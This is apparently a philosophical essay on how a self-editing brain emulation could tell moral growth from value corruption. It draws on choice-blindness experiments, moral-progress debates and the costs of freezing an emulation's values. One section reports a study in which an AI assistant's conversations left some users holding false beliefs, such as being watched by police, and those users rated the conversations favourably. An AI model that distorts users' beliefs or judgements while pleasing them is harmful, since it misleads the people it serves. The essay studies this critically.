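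These studies show that patients can misjudge how they have changed, but not that an intervention in the brain usually leaves people estranged from themselves. *Becoming more oneself?* describes a study in which Pham and colleagues tested 40 people with Parkinson's disease before surgery and three months after it. Close relatives reported that the patients had become less inclined to think about consequences before acting, but the patients rated themselves as unchanged in this respect.

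The relatives' reports may be biased. They knew about the operation and may have been watching for side effects, and a wife who has grown used to a cautious, dependent husband may call him reckless when he goes out alone. But her report still matters because he may not fully notice the change himself. Thinking ahead is one of the abilities people use to notice that they have stopped thinking ahead. If Ana's edit made her impulsive, her own report that she felt the same would be weaker evidence than her colleagues' records of what she had prescribed.

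### Defending an opinion one never held

Patients live with a real change, but in experiments on "choice blindness" psychologists change only the record of what a person chose. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the first such experiment, in which participants picked the more attractive of two faces. The experimenter sometimes used a card trick to hand them the other photograph, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants missed 87 per cent of the swaps at the time, and some praised features that only the rejected face had.

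People might care too little about strangers' faces to notice the trick, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tried it with moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles. The others rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor e-mail to fight crime and terrorism.

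The statements on the first page were printed on a slip of paper stuck lightly over a version with the opposite meaning. When a participant folded that page behind the clipboard, a patch of stronger glue there pulled off the slip. She then turned back to find her ratings beside the reversed statements. If she had strongly agreed that the government should be forbidden to read e-mail, her form now showed that she strongly agreed it should be permitted. The experimenter asked her to read out and explain three answers, two of them reversed.

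Participants corrected only 47 per cent of the reversals, even counting those who said afterwards that something had felt wrong. Sixty-nine per cent of participants accepted at least one of their two reversed answers, and 53 per cent argued at least once for the opposite of their original view. Hall and colleagues counted a participant as doing so only if three raters all agreed after reading transcripts of the explanations without knowing which answers were genuine.

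Participants noticed a reversal more often if they had given an extreme rating, but they still missed 31 per cent of the reversals that turned a 1 into a 9 or a 9 into a 1. People who described their moral opinions as strong were no more likely to notice than anyone else. Politically active participants noticed reversals more often on issues in the news than on general principles.

These figures allow a rough estimate of what a person's approval is worth. Suppose that people always stand by an answer that nobody has altered. They also stood by about 53 per cent of the reversed ones, so

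weight of standing by an answer = 1 ÷ 0.53, or about 1.9 to 1.

If an answer is equally likely to be genuine or reversed, hearing the participant stand by it should raise confidence that it is genuine from 50 per cent to only about 65 per cent. Later approval was far weaker evidence in the earlier illustration, because 98 per cent of corrupted selves approved. But the people in the park still had all their old values, which is presumably how they caught nearly half of the reversals.

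Hall and colleagues resist the conclusion that the participants had no real opinions, because the issues were prominent and the average reversal moved an answer by 4.4 points on a nine-point scale. A milder explanation is that people assume they meant what they ticked, which is usually sensible. Most of these questions also have respectable arguments on both sides, so a woman who opposes surveillance may know why others support it, and give their reasons when she sees her form marked in favor.

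Even on the milder explanation, the experiment raises a problem for any test that relies on a person's ability to explain her values. Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu thought that someone should be able to give reasons for a value that is authentically hers. Many of these participants gave reasons for a view moments after rejecting it. Ana's fluency in defending calm doctors is therefore weak evidence that her reasons led her to the value, because she could have found them afterwards.

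Hall and colleagues told everyone about the trick at the end, and could only speculate that the reversed opinions might otherwise have lasted. Thomas Strandberg and colleagues tested this in "False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes" (2018). They secretly reversed some of the answers that 140 people had given about political issues. One group only confirmed the altered answers, while the other also argued for them. Participants again corrected about half of the alterations. Both groups had shifted towards the false answers when they rated the same issues later in the session and again a week afterwards, and the group that argued for the answers had shifted considerably further. A second experiment with 232 people gave the same results.

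These results show only a shift on a rating scale over a week, which falls well short of a lasting conversion. But people who explained the false opinion moved further than those who only accepted it, which complicates the otherwise sensible advice to ask someone to justify a change. If Ana's colleagues ask her every morning to justify her new calmness, they may strengthen it. It would be safer to also ask her for the best case against the edit, or to ask before she has committed herself to an answer.

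The experiments also show that Ana's written list of what she meant to keep will protect her only if nobody can alter it. If the hospital changed "stay late with frightened patients" to "leave on time", she might well accept the new version and explain why it is good for her patients. A copy of her earlier self would be harder to falsify because it could answer questions the list did not cover, but someone with full access to the hospital's computers could edit the copy too.

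### What observers mean by "not herself"

If Ana is an unreliable witness, her colleagues might be better ones, because they have not been edited and may notice within days that she has stopped staying late. But when they say she is no longer herself, they seem to mean more than that she has changed.

In five experiments reported in "The Essential Moral Self" (2014), Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols asked participants how far someone would remain the same person after losing or changing various parts of his mind. In one, a patient received a partial brain transplant, and the researchers varied what he lost as a result. Participants thought that losing his moral conscience changed who he was more than losing his memories, his desires or his ability to recognise objects. These cases were imaginary, but Strohminger and Nichols later surveyed 248 relatives of people with degenerative diseases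 and found something similar. Relatives of people with frontotemporal dementia, which tends to damage social and moral behaviour, were the most likely to feel that the patient had become a stranger. Across the survey, changes in moral traits predicted this feeling better than memory loss did.

This explains why an edit that made Ana colder would alarm her colleagues more than one that gave her a perfect memory, but not how they would react to an edit that made her kinder. Kevin Tobia studied this in "Personal Identity and the Phineas Gage Effect" (2015). Gage was a railway foreman whose character reportedly got worse after an iron rod passed through his head in 1848. Some participants read about a kind man who became cruel after such an accident, and others read about a cruel man who became kind. The two men had changed by about the same amount, but participants were more inclined to say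 that the man who became cruel was no longer the same person.

Sarah Molouki and Daniel Bartels (2017) found that people judge their own futures in much the same way. In five studies, participants thought improving would disrupt their sense of being the same person less than declining would. A decline seemed especially disruptive to people who had expected to improve, and less so to people who had expected to decline.

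Asking whether a person still seems to be herself is not enough to detect corruption, because the observer must first decide what counts as worse. In "Value Judgments and the True Self" (2014), George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe asked people about characters who had changed. Participants were more likely to see a character's true self in behaviour they thought good. When liberals and conservatives disagreed about a change, each side tended to see the true self in the behaviour it preferred.

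Erler's gay man from a religious community therefore seems typical. If Ana starts to care about animals, a vegetarian colleague may say that her real self has emerged, while a colleague who raises pigs may say that she has lost herself. Both would be sincere, but we could have predicted their judgments from their own views on animals, so neither would tell us anything new about Ana.

Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom objected in 2018 that much of this research confuses being very different with being a different person. A participant who says a man is "not the same person" may mean only that he is very different, and most people would still expect him to pay his old debts. This is a good objection to treating the experiments as evidence about survival. It matters less for authenticity, because when Ana's colleagues complain that she is not herself, they usually mean that she is very different,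 not that she is someone else.

The same attitudes may affect which edits people choose. In a 2008 study by Jason Riis, Joseph Simmons and Geoffrey Goodwin, young people were much less willing to take a drug that would boost traits they thought fundamental to who they were, such as kindness, than one that would improve their concentration. They became more willing if an advertisement said that the drug would enable them to be who they were. This reluctance might help protect an emulation from careless edits to its conscience, but describing the edits differently could weaken it. The reluctance might also discourage people from making edits that would make them kinder.

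### Predicting one's own change

Prior endorsement depends on foresight, and people may expect to change less than they do. Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 for "The End of History Illusion" (2013). Some participants described how much they had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change over the next ten. At every age, people reported more change in their personalities, preferences and basic values over the past decade than people ten years younger predicted for the same stretch of life. In a smaller study, participants said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band perform in ten years, but only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago perform now.

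Critics have pointed out weaknesses in the comparison. Quoidbach and his colleagues mostly did not follow the same people for ten years, so they compared one group's forecasts with another group's memories. People may exaggerate how much they have changed, perhaps because they like to think they have matured. For personality, the researchers checked the memories against a separate survey that had questioned its participants twice, about a decade apart, and found them roughly right, but they had no such check for values.

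Another difficulty is that a forecast of no change can be reasonable. Someone may be sure that his taste in music will change but have no idea how. If he has to predict how he will answer a questionnaire in ten years, his present answers may be his best guess. He would then seem to expect his taste to stay the same, even though he expects it to change.

Even if the illusion is real, it would apply more to gradual drift than to a planned edit, because Ana knows she is about to change something and an edited copy could show her roughly what. The illusion would do more harm over a long series of edits. Each evening she might correctly expect the next edit to be small, but still be far too confident that the woman who finishes the series will resemble her.

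### Moral learning in conversations with an AI

Most of these experiments lasted about an hour. Researchers can also look for altered values in the records a few companies now hold of people discussing their marriages and quarrels at length with an AI assistant. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. To protect privacy, the researchers had language models classify the conversations and did not read the transcripts themselves.

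They looked for three sorts of harm, in which a user comes to believe something false, makes value judgements that are not authentically hers, or acts against her values. They distinguished the potential for harm from harm that had occurred. A conversation has the potential to distort a user's value judgements if she hands them over to the assistant, for example by repeatedly asking whether she is a good person. Severe potential for each sort of harm appeared in between one in ten thousand and one in a thousand conversations. In the conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort value judgements, users nearly always asked directly for a moral verdict, often on a partner or relative, and rarely disputed the answer.

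To identify harm that had occurred, Sharma and colleagues needed a rule to separate distorted values from moral learning. They told the classifier to count a change as distortion only if the user took on a value because of the assistant and later regretted or disowned it for that reason. The change counts as learning if she reflected on the assistant's view and felt that the result represented her values, even if she reversed her position. Signs of learning include arguing back, feeling relief or clarity, and saying "I've decided" instead of "you convinced me". If the evidence is unclear, the classifier should answer "unknown".

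The rule for distorted beliefs is quite different, because it requires the belief to be false.

| | Distorted belief | Distorted value |
|---|---|---|
| What the classifier looks for | The user now holds a false belief because of the assistant | The user adopted a value because of the assistant and later disowned it |
| A user who remains content | Can count as distorted | Cannot count as distorted |
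| Share of conversations | 0.048 per cent, or about 720 | None found |

Most of the users with distorted beliefs kept those beliefs. Some had become convinced that the police or intelligence agencies were watching them, and had ended relationships or confronted the supposed conspirators. The classifier could count these users as harmed even if they had no regrets, because it could compare their beliefs with the facts. It had no such standard for values, so it had to rely on the user's later judgment. Under this rule, a man whom the assistant had talked into contempt for his wife could not count as distorted if he was glad of the change.

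The absence of detected cases is therefore weak evidence that the assistant left people's values alone, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. Their method could find a distorted value only if the user expressed regret in the same conversation, and people may take years to realise that they have lost themselves in a relationship. The method could also mistake learning for distortion, since someone who hears a good argument may say "you convinced me" to be honest about where her new view came from.

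The labels vary in quality. For the ratings of potential harm and of related risks such as dependence on the assistant, the researchers compared the classifier with a human on 50 conversations, 350 ratings in all. On a four-level scale, the two agreed exactly on 74 per cent of ratings and came within one level of each other on 96 per cent, which is respectable for spotting broad patterns. For false beliefs and regretted actions that had actually occurred, the researchers refined the classifier's instructions until its labels matched their own on a handful of real examples. They could not find any real examples of distorted values, so nobody knows how well that label works.

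Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received more approval than average, as did those in which users had adopted false beliefs. Conversations labelled as containing distorted values received much less. But the label requires regret, so low ratings are expected from the definition alone and don't show that people dislike having their values distorted. The researchers also had not confirmed that the label identifies real cases.

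The finding about false beliefs is more useful because there was a standard other than the user's satisfaction. People who had been misled were more pleased than average. This fits the worry that people may later endorse a change because of what it has done to them. It does not prove that the same happens with values, but it makes it hard to treat contentment as a sign that nothing has gone wrong.

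### From patients to emulations

Some of this evidence may make self-editing look more dangerous than it would be. Patients with Parkinson's disease have a worsening illness, and the electrodes affect many cells at once. Nobody can rerun a patient's last two years without the operation to see whether his marriage would have failed anyway. An emulation like Ana could compare an edited copy of herself with an unedited one that had spent the same months on the same ward. Her sister could talk to both without knowing which was which, which would avoid the main weakness of the relatives' reports in Pham's study. If her sister couldn't tell them apart, Ana would have better evidence that her character was intact than any patient has had.

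In other respects an emulation would be worse off. Stimulation rarely seems to replace what patients most care about, and they usually keep enough of their old outlook to complain. The people in the park had lost only an accurate record of their answers. An edit could remove a concern along with any sense that it was missing, and no experiment on biological people has tested what happens then. If people whose values were untouched missed about half the reversals, it seems safe to expect that a mind whose values had changed would miss more, but how many more is a guess.

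The evidence about observers may carry over best, because the people doing the judging could remain ordinary human beings. Ana's colleagues would probably still see whatever they admired in her as her true self. They could reduce this problem by recording what she does, such as how long she stays with frightened patients and whether she tells families the truth, before discussing whether she is still herself. If her colleagues were also emulations who had been editing themselves every evening, their idea of an ordinary doctor might have shifted along with hers.

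## Can moral growth be recognized by where it leads?

Ana's colleagues could judge her change by whether she now cares about the right things, regardless of who approved of it or how it came about. On this test, a change is growth if the new values are better than the old ones. As expected, Chuck's change then counts as corruption, even though he controlled every step of his descent into cruelty, and Mike's counts as growth, even though manipulators made him kind while he slept. Most people also judge each other this way in everyday life. But whoever applies the test has to know which values are better, and people often disagree about that.

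### What "better" can mean

For a moral realist, Ana's concern for animals is an improvement if animal suffering really matters, even if every self she could become rejected that concern.

An anti-realist has to build the standard out of somebody's attitudes. The simplest way is to use the judge's present values, so that "better" means "closer to what I care about now". But then almost any past will look like an approach to the present. Suppose Ana has a hundred yes-or-no answers about what matters, and every month she picks five at random and settles each by tossing a coin. Her values are going nowhere. If she compares herself with her old backups, however, she will find that

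expected agreement with her self of k months ago = 50 + 50 × 0.95ᵏ per cent.

Ana's backup from five years ago agrees with her on about 52 answers, the one from two years ago on 65, the one from last year on 77, and last month's on 97 or 98. To today's Ana, this looks like a long, steady improvement in her judgment, but the Ana of five years ago, if she could look ahead, would see an equally steady decline.

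A measure of moral progress can also reward a system for predicting change, whether or not the change is good. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trained language models on texts from each century from the 13th to the 21st, to stand in for the people of those times. It then tested whether an AI system could anticipate moral progress, by scoring how close the system's values came to those of later centuries, with more weight on the more distant ones. A high score shows that the system predicted where people's values went. If Europe had returned to burning heretics, the same formula would have rewarded a system for predicting it.

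More careful anti-realists have a better standard. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street, 2006) describes a view on which a judgement is true for someone if it would survive her testing all her judgements against each other. A man who thinks he may treat outsiders worse is mistaken if such testing would lead him to give up that view, however sure he is now. This standard allows for real mistakes, including recent ones. But after a deep edit, the earlier and the later Ana could each be right by her own standard, as they could on Yudkowsky's theory of extrapolated volition.

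A realist avoids that result, but she has no way of looking up the moral truth, and must rely on the judgements she already has. Both sides could therefore use some evidence of improvement that doesn't assume the new value is correct. (A person who thinks there are no moral standards at all can't speak of progress in the first place, as the Blog of the APA's *Vindicating Moral Progress* (2021) points out.)

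### The abolition of slavery

Such evidence may come from the explanation of the change. An explanation is vindicating if it traces the new value to something that tends to improve people's judgement, such as better information, hearing from those who suffered, or the removal of a self-serving bias. It is debunking if it traces the value to something that would have instilled a worse one just as well.

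Abolition is a good test case because hardly anyone now doubts that it was progress. According to HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023), the British campaign spread faster than anyone could have predicted, with large numbers of petitions and a boycott of slave-grown sugar. The campaign stalled after a conservative backlash to the French Revolution, but activists in Britain and resistance by enslaved people revived it. Parliament abolished the slave trade in 1807 and slavery in 1833.

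Information played a smaller part than one might expect. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, argues that people had long been able to see that slavery was wrong but treated it as the way the world worked. The campaigners' diagram of a slave ship with 454 people in its hold mostly made readers look at what they had preferred not to think about. One false belief did collapse, though. Defenders of slavery had claimed that the enslaved were captives from just wars whose masters had spared their lives, and in the mid-18th century critics began to treat this as a convenient fiction.

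The philosopher Philip Kitcher thinks of moral progress as solving problems, not as getting nearer to a truth, and hearing from those who suffered is central to his work. Kitcher's *Moral Progress* (2021) distinguishes problems of exclusion, in which people ignore the complaints of the oppressed, from problems of false consciousness, in which the oppressed have absorbed society's view of them and do not complain. He proposes procedures for listening to complaints and for reviewing the roles that a society considers suitable for each group. The abolitionists did badly by this measure. Brown says that none of them really asked enslaved people what they wanted, and that nearly all expected the people they freed to go on working much as before, only without slavery.

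That omission may have mattered a great deal. Anderson (2015), in *Moral bias and corrective practices*, finds that arguments such as the Golden Rule did little to shift the biases of slavery's American defenders. She thinks people correct such biases better by trying new ways of living together, as long as everyone affected can take part and help interpret the results. In *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014), she treats the societies that came after slavery as experiments of this kind.

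Did abolition remove a self-serving bias? The British movement arose when the slave trade was at its height, so its supporters were not just abandoning an unprofitable business. But Brown found that almost all of them had some other purpose that mattered to them at least as much as abolition. Thomas Clarkson, the campaign's most important figure in England, was 23 or 24 and hoped to make his name. The Quakers, who supplied much of the organization, had first given up slaveholding partly to strengthen their identity as Quakers. During the quarrel that led to the American Revolution, politicians on both sides of the Atlantic found it useful to blame each other for slavery.

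Brown stresses that these mixed motives do not make the abolitionists insincere. But the motives make it harder to say that abolition won because people saw the injustice more clearly. The spread of abolition to the rest of the world is even weaker evidence for that claim. Brown believes that no country abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or force, and a navy can impose a bad policy as easily as a good one. The careers organization 80,000 Hours, summarizing an interview with Brown, adds that if abolition had been inevitable, we would expect several independent movements in history, but only one seems to have lasted.

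John Newton's life raises the same doubt about a single person. He captained slave ships and, though deeply religious, had no scruples about it. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* recounts that he looked back in horror only once the abolitionist movement had begun to challenge the trade seriously. He may have finally understood what he had done or moved with the opinion around him, and quite possibly both.

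I think the history only partly vindicates abolition. It also shows that abolition was a matter of luck, since Brown thinks slavery could have lasted well into the 20th century. But a lucky change can still be an improvement, just as a drug works equally well if a chemist discovered it because she left a dish uncovered.

### Convergence, and the evolutionary challenge

The philosopher Michael Huemer thinks a much broader pattern vindicates modern values. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (Huemer, 2016), he points out that attitudes to slavery, torture, war, conquest, democracy and women's suffrage have all become more liberal, by which he means more favourable to the equality and dignity of persons and more opposed to gratuitous violence. Europe's murder rate also fell, from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. These changes fit together, have continued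 for centuries and have reached nearly every society, so they don't look like the random drift of Ana's coin tosses. Scientific beliefs converged in a similar way because people gradually got closer to the facts, and Huemer concludes that people came to share liberal values for the same reason.

His proposed mechanism is that few people can see far beyond the norms of their own society, but some in each generation see slightly further, and these reformers tend to be more reasonable and influential than their opponents. John Locke, for example, argued for tolerating other religions but could not accept tolerating atheists. Once people had accepted Locke's view, a later generation could extend tolerance to atheists.

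On Huemer's account, the injustice of slavery made abolition predictable, though it did not physically cause anything. Moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, he argues, and people tend to abolish what they consider seriously unjust. But this explanation would fit any outcome. If the whole world had come to prize obedience over the same centuries, in religion, politics, marriage and work, a philosopher who grew up there could write that moral beliefs tend to become more accurate, that disobedience is wrong, and that its decline was therefore predictable. Our only basis for calling our own change progress and his view an error would be the premise that moral beliefs tend to improve, and he would be just as confident of that premise.

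Huemer's critics add that convergence has other explanations, such as trade, technology, schooling, the need for large societies to cooperate, lessons from history and people's efforts to be consistent. The last two seem closer to vindicating the convergence, since someone who changes her mind because she has noticed a contradiction has changed it for a reason. And if Brown is right about British power, some of the countries that agree about slavery did not reach that view independently, so their agreement should not be counted as separate evidence.

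Street's challenge is more general. Natural selection has strongly influenced what people value, for instance by making them care for their own children and repay favours. A realist has to explain how that influence relates to the moral truth. If it is unrelated, it would be an astonishing coincidence if our values matched that truth. Reflection would not solve the problem, because we can only test some of our values against others that natural selection also shaped. Street compares this to sorting "contaminated materials with contaminated tools".

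The realist can answer that selection favoured ancestors who grasped moral truths, as it favoured fast cheetahs. Street replies with a simpler explanation, that ancestors who felt they had to protect their children left more descendants whether or not the feeling was correct. She concludes that values depend on our attitudes.

Huemer answers that evolution cannot account for liberal values. If they had always helped people reproduce, they should have appeared long ago. If they never did, evolutionary origins discredit only the old values. And if they began to help only recently, genes could not have changed fast enough to explain the shift in attitudes, since segregation laws in the United States ended only in the 1960s. This argument is convincing about genes, but it doesn't fully answer Street's point about reflection, because people may have rejected slavery by using sympathy and a sense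 of fairness that evolution gave them.

Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, replies instead by defending the idea that selection tracked moral truths. A common response, discussed in *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), is that Street's argument would also undermine independent reasons for belief, which few people are willing to give up. Graber (2012), in *Medusa's Gaze Reflected*, argues that anti-realists face a Darwinian dilemma of their own.

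This dispute bears on editing even if it remains unsettled. Street says that her dilemma is not specifically about Darwin, and that any cause would raise it if it influenced our values extensively enough. An edit is such a cause, but Ana may have studied the question about animals before making it, whereas natural selection involved no such study. If she edits on a whim, she would arrive at the right values only by chance.

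### Four marks of growth

A judge can recognize some signs of growth without sharing the new value. Each sign distinguishes many good changes from bad ones, but each has exceptions.

Someone who has grown morally can usually explain why she used to be wrong. Former supporters of slavery could explain their old view by the profits, their distance from the plantations and the false stories told about captives. But being able to explain an old value does not show that it was wrong. Suppose a mother deletes her special love for her son, so that he matters no more to her than a stranger. Natural selection favoured parents who had her old attitude, which explains it very well, but few people would call her change growth.

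A value that has survived criticism also deserves more trust than one that only admirers have examined. But bad values can survive criticism too, sometimes by becoming more idealistic. *How we Learned that Slavery is Wrong* (Ryrie, 2015) describes how some Protestants defended slavery in increasingly idealistic terms as others attacked it, until they believed in what they had once tolerated as an unavoidable evil.

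Another sign of moral growth is that the person has lost no relevant information. She still knows what her old self knew and notices what her old self noticed, whereas a corrupted person has often stopped noticing something. A skilled torturer is a counterexample, because he understands how much his victim suffers and uses that knowledge. This sign is also less neutral than it looks, because people with different values disagree about which information is relevant.

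We reasonably suspect a change that mainly serves the person who makes it, but self-interest does not reliably distinguish corruption from growth. A fanatic may give up his money, his family and his life for a terrible cause. Growth can also benefit the person who changes, as when a woman stops believing, as she always has, that she deserves less than her brothers. She may gain more than anyone from that change. If such changes did not count as growth, Kitcher's problem of false consciousness would be impossible to solve.

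All four marks together may be weaker evidence of growth than Ana might hope, because they may not occur independently. If they did, and each were twice as common in growth as in corruption, the combination would favour growth by 2⁴, or 16 to 1. But the fanatic's devotion can help give him all four marks. He may explain his old life as blindness, answer every critic, remember everything he used to believe and sacrifice himself.

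The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell also warn, in *A Pluralistic, Dynamic Conception of Moral Progress*, a chapter of their 2018 book, that abandoning an old norm may turn out not to be progress once the long-term effects are clear. Their example is the norm against unmarried women having children. They say that keeping this norm might possibly be better, all things considered, in an unjust society that gives poor mothers little support. They also think that concern for outsiders is widespread and stable only in favourable conditions. A value that Ana adopts while she is safe and rested might therefore not last if the hospital threatened to switch her off.

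### Comparing copies that reflect apart

A mind that can be copied can test whether a change in its values would happen again. Nobody can test this for abolition, because nobody can rerun the 18th century. Ana could start eleven copies from one saved state and compare their values after a year apart. If they all came to care about animals despite having different experiences, her own concern would look less like an accident.

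As with the fifty copies that might advise her about her distress, agreement could still come from a flaw they all started with. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance of a flaw that will lead most of the copies to the wrong answer, however long they think. Without the flaw, each copy has an independent 80 per cent chance of being right. Then

chance that the majority is right = 0.9 × chance that it is right without the flaw.

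This is 72 per cent with one copy, about 81 with three, and about 89 with eleven. A million copies would not raise it above 90. The flaw might be an earlier edit that Ana has forgotten, or a prejudice she grew up with.

She can do better by varying the starting points. Ten copies could begin with no concern for animals and ten with strong concern. If the two groups moved towards each other, the result would not depend on where they started on that question. If each group spent the year finding better arguments for its original value, Ana would learn that her reflection mostly protects the values she starts with. Copies of other people would be more independent, particularly copies of a patient or someone else affected by the change. But even they would share whatever biases all human beings have. Street points out that if we had evolved more like lions, males might feel that some situations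 called for killing another male's young, and reflective lions might find this quite reasonable.

Disagreement among the copies is equally hard to interpret. They may have had different experiences in a different order, or there may be several good ways to live. One copy might devote itself to the ward and another to music without either being corrupt. A lone dissenter may also be the copy that has grown. If someone had copied a typical slave trader eleven times in 1750 and one copy had come back an abolitionist, the other ten would have outvoted it. Asking the dissenting copy what it had seen, then showing the same thing to the others, would be more useful than a vote.

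Realists and anti-realists would interpret the result differently. A realist would treat agreement among the copies as fallible evidence about what matters. On the view Street describes, what is better for Ana is what would survive her fullest reflection, so well-run copies come closer to showing the answer itself. That view makes it harder to say the starting state is flawed, unless Ana has other values that would lead her to reject the flaw.

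### Lowered distress and widened concern

Ana's edit to her distress made her calmer and made her care less about her patients' suffering. The marks apply quite differently to these two results and to her concern for animals.

| | Being calmer | Caring less about patients | Caring about animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the old error | Yes, if she was lying awake over deaths nobody could prevent | No, she can say only that caring was tiring | Yes, the suffering was out of sight and ignoring it was convenient |
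| Survives critics | Probably | Doubtful once frightened patients have their say | Partly, since a farmer may show that some of it is sentimental |
| Loses no relevant information | Only if she still notices fear as quickly | Probably not, because she has less reason to look | Yes, if she stays attentive on the ward |
| Does not mainly serve her | It helps her sleep, but may help patients too | It serves her | It costs her time, though some friends will admire her |

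Street's discussion of pain helps to separate the two effects of the edit. She mentions patients who said, after certain drugs or operations, that they felt the same sensation as before but it no longer bothered them. On a definition she finds plausible, the sensation had stopped being pain, because a sensation is painful only if the creature feeling it is inclined to avoid it. Something similar may be true of Ana's distress. If it no longer troubles her, most of what was bad about it for her has gone. But her patients' pain bothers them as much as before, and changing her own feelings doesn't make it any less bad for them. She seems to have mistaken the relief of her own distress for evidence about their suffering.

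Ana's concern for animals does better, although Kitcher's method relies on complaints, and hens cannot voice theirs, so someone has to infer them from the hens' behavior. Brown compares slavery to eating meat, which he thinks people know is cruel but keep doing because everyone does. A colleague who doubts that animals matter much will not accept the comparison, but he can still check whether Ana answers his objections, whether she exaggerates what chickens feel, and whether she has begun to neglect the ward.

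These checks give the same results whether she came to care by reading or by an edit made on a whim. If the edit happened to give her a value that passes them all, her colleagues would have some reason to think she had improved, though she would have done little to deserve credit for it.

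## What does it cost to freeze an emulation's values, and what to let them wander?

If Ana keeps editing herself on a whim, some bad edits will pass her colleagues' checks. The hospital could avoid that risk by freezing her values, but she would then keep any flaws they have now. The choice matters more for an emulation than for a human doctor, because an emulation doesn't have to die and may have thousands of copies.

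### What freezing could mean

The mildest form of freezing is a ban on edits to values. Ana could still read, argue with colleagues and get used to watching people die, and any of these might change what she cares about. So a ban would stop sudden changes but not ordinary drift, including drift caused by mistakes in how her software imitates learning. She could also change her values by accident while editing something else, such as her sleep.

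A stricter method is to fix a value in place. The philosopher William MacAskill describes this in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025). A religious zealot who could edit his mind might make himself certain of his faith whatever he learned. Someone else might give himself a wish to obey a particular teacher and a wish never to lose that wish. Ana could fix her concern for her patients in the same way. But if she later came to believe that some of them were only pretending to suffer, she would treat them differently, even though her concern was as strong as ever.

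To prevent that, the hospital would have to control what Ana learns and thinks about. It is hard to block only the learning that affects values, because the same information often has other uses. A paper on painkillers for hens might teach her some pharmacology and also make her care about hens. Limiting what she thinks about could also do harm. In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company that builds an emulation called Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers and, as one of many safety measures, gives her a strong aversion to reflecting on her own values. A doctor who could not bear to ask whether she had treated someone badly would make the same mistake again.

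The most thorough way to freeze an emulation's values is to reset it regularly. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes groups of copies willing to be deleted for their shared aims. The group saves one emulation's state and examines copies of it with psychological tests, staged situations and direct inspection of the software. Once the emulation's loyalties are clear, the group makes as many copies as it needs. Each works for a limited time, and a fresh copy from the same saved state replaces it before experience can change its values.

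A reset also erases whatever the copy has learned. If the hospital restarted Ana from the same file every Monday, a patient on a three-month course of treatment would have to introduce himself to her 13 times. She could leave notes for her successor, but if these took a day to read, each new Ana would spend a seventh of her week reading them. If the notes persuaded her to care about hens, they would also bring back a change the hospital was trying to prevent.

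Shulman suggests saving a new snapshot after a copy has learned what it needs for a job. This keeps the learning, but also any change in values that came with it, so someone has to inspect each snapshot. The economist Robin Hanson, who has written a book about a society of emulations, argues in *Shulman On Superorgs* that a large mind's values may not separate easily from the rest of it, and that finding and removing differences could be expensive. He adds that copies which have adapted to different tasks may be impossible to merge. If so, a group that allows only short-lived copies of one version would innovate less, and its all-purpose worker might be worse at each task than a specialist.

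### Errors that nobody can correct

MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* made "value lock-in" one of its main concerns. Hanson's review, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, explains the term as a future point at which the values that control actions stop changing. MacAskill now prefers the broader definition in "AGI and Lock-in", by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, under which a feature of society is locked in once there is much less uncertainty about how it will turn out in the long run. Values can therefore be locked in while still changing. If Ana could edit everything except her trust in the hospital's management, she might change a great deal over the years and still end up wherever the managers wanted.

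The main drawback of freezing an emulation's values is that its present mistakes become permanent. If somebody had emulated John Newton while he was a slave-ship captain and frozen the emulation's values, it would still have no scruples about the slave trade today, and each of its copies could captain a ship.

MacAskill points out that death has always limited how long one person's values can hold power. He imagines Stalin uploading himself in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. MacAskill also wonders whether moral progress depends partly on new generations replacing old ones, as Max Planck thought scientific progress did. Newton's change of heart shows that people can improve within a lifetime too. A society of frozen emulations would lose both routes to improvement.

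A short freeze can also turn into a long one. In MacAskill's example, the leaders of a world government secure their power for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, and then another 40. Seven such rounds, each twice as long as the last, would last 1,270 years. If each round independently had a 95 per cent chance of success, the chance of completing all seven would be about 70 per cent, so the argument is strongest if each round also makes the next one safer. That could easily happen in a hospital if the managers froze the staff's values for a year and then asked the frozen staff whether to renew the freeze, because the staff would probably agree.

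Even good values may fit new circumstances badly. Ana's rule of staying with frightened patients suited a ward where she could be in only one place. If she can run a copy for every patient, somebody will always be free to stay, but each copy may have to be deleted afterwards. If the patient is an emulation too, she could pause him until the danger passed, but she cannot tell from her rule whether that would be kind or would be abandoning him. To decide, she would have to think about why she valued staying, and a strict freeze might prevent that.

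The hospital could instead freeze a procedure for revising Ana's values. MacAskill thinks the American founders may have done something like this, since the liberal values in their Constitution have lasted more than 250 years in a modified but recognisable form. A procedure adapts better than a fixed list of values, but it can also contain mistakes. If the procedure let only doctors propose changes, Ana might never learn what her patients disliked about her.

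### Does freezing wrong the emulation?

If Ana is a person, freezing her may wrong her even if everyone else benefits. Bradley and Saad list ten wrongs that Emma's makers plausibly commit against her, and three bear directly on freezing. The makers destroy persons when they delete copies, brainwash Emma when they remove beliefs they dislike, and stunt her when they limit her ability to change herself.

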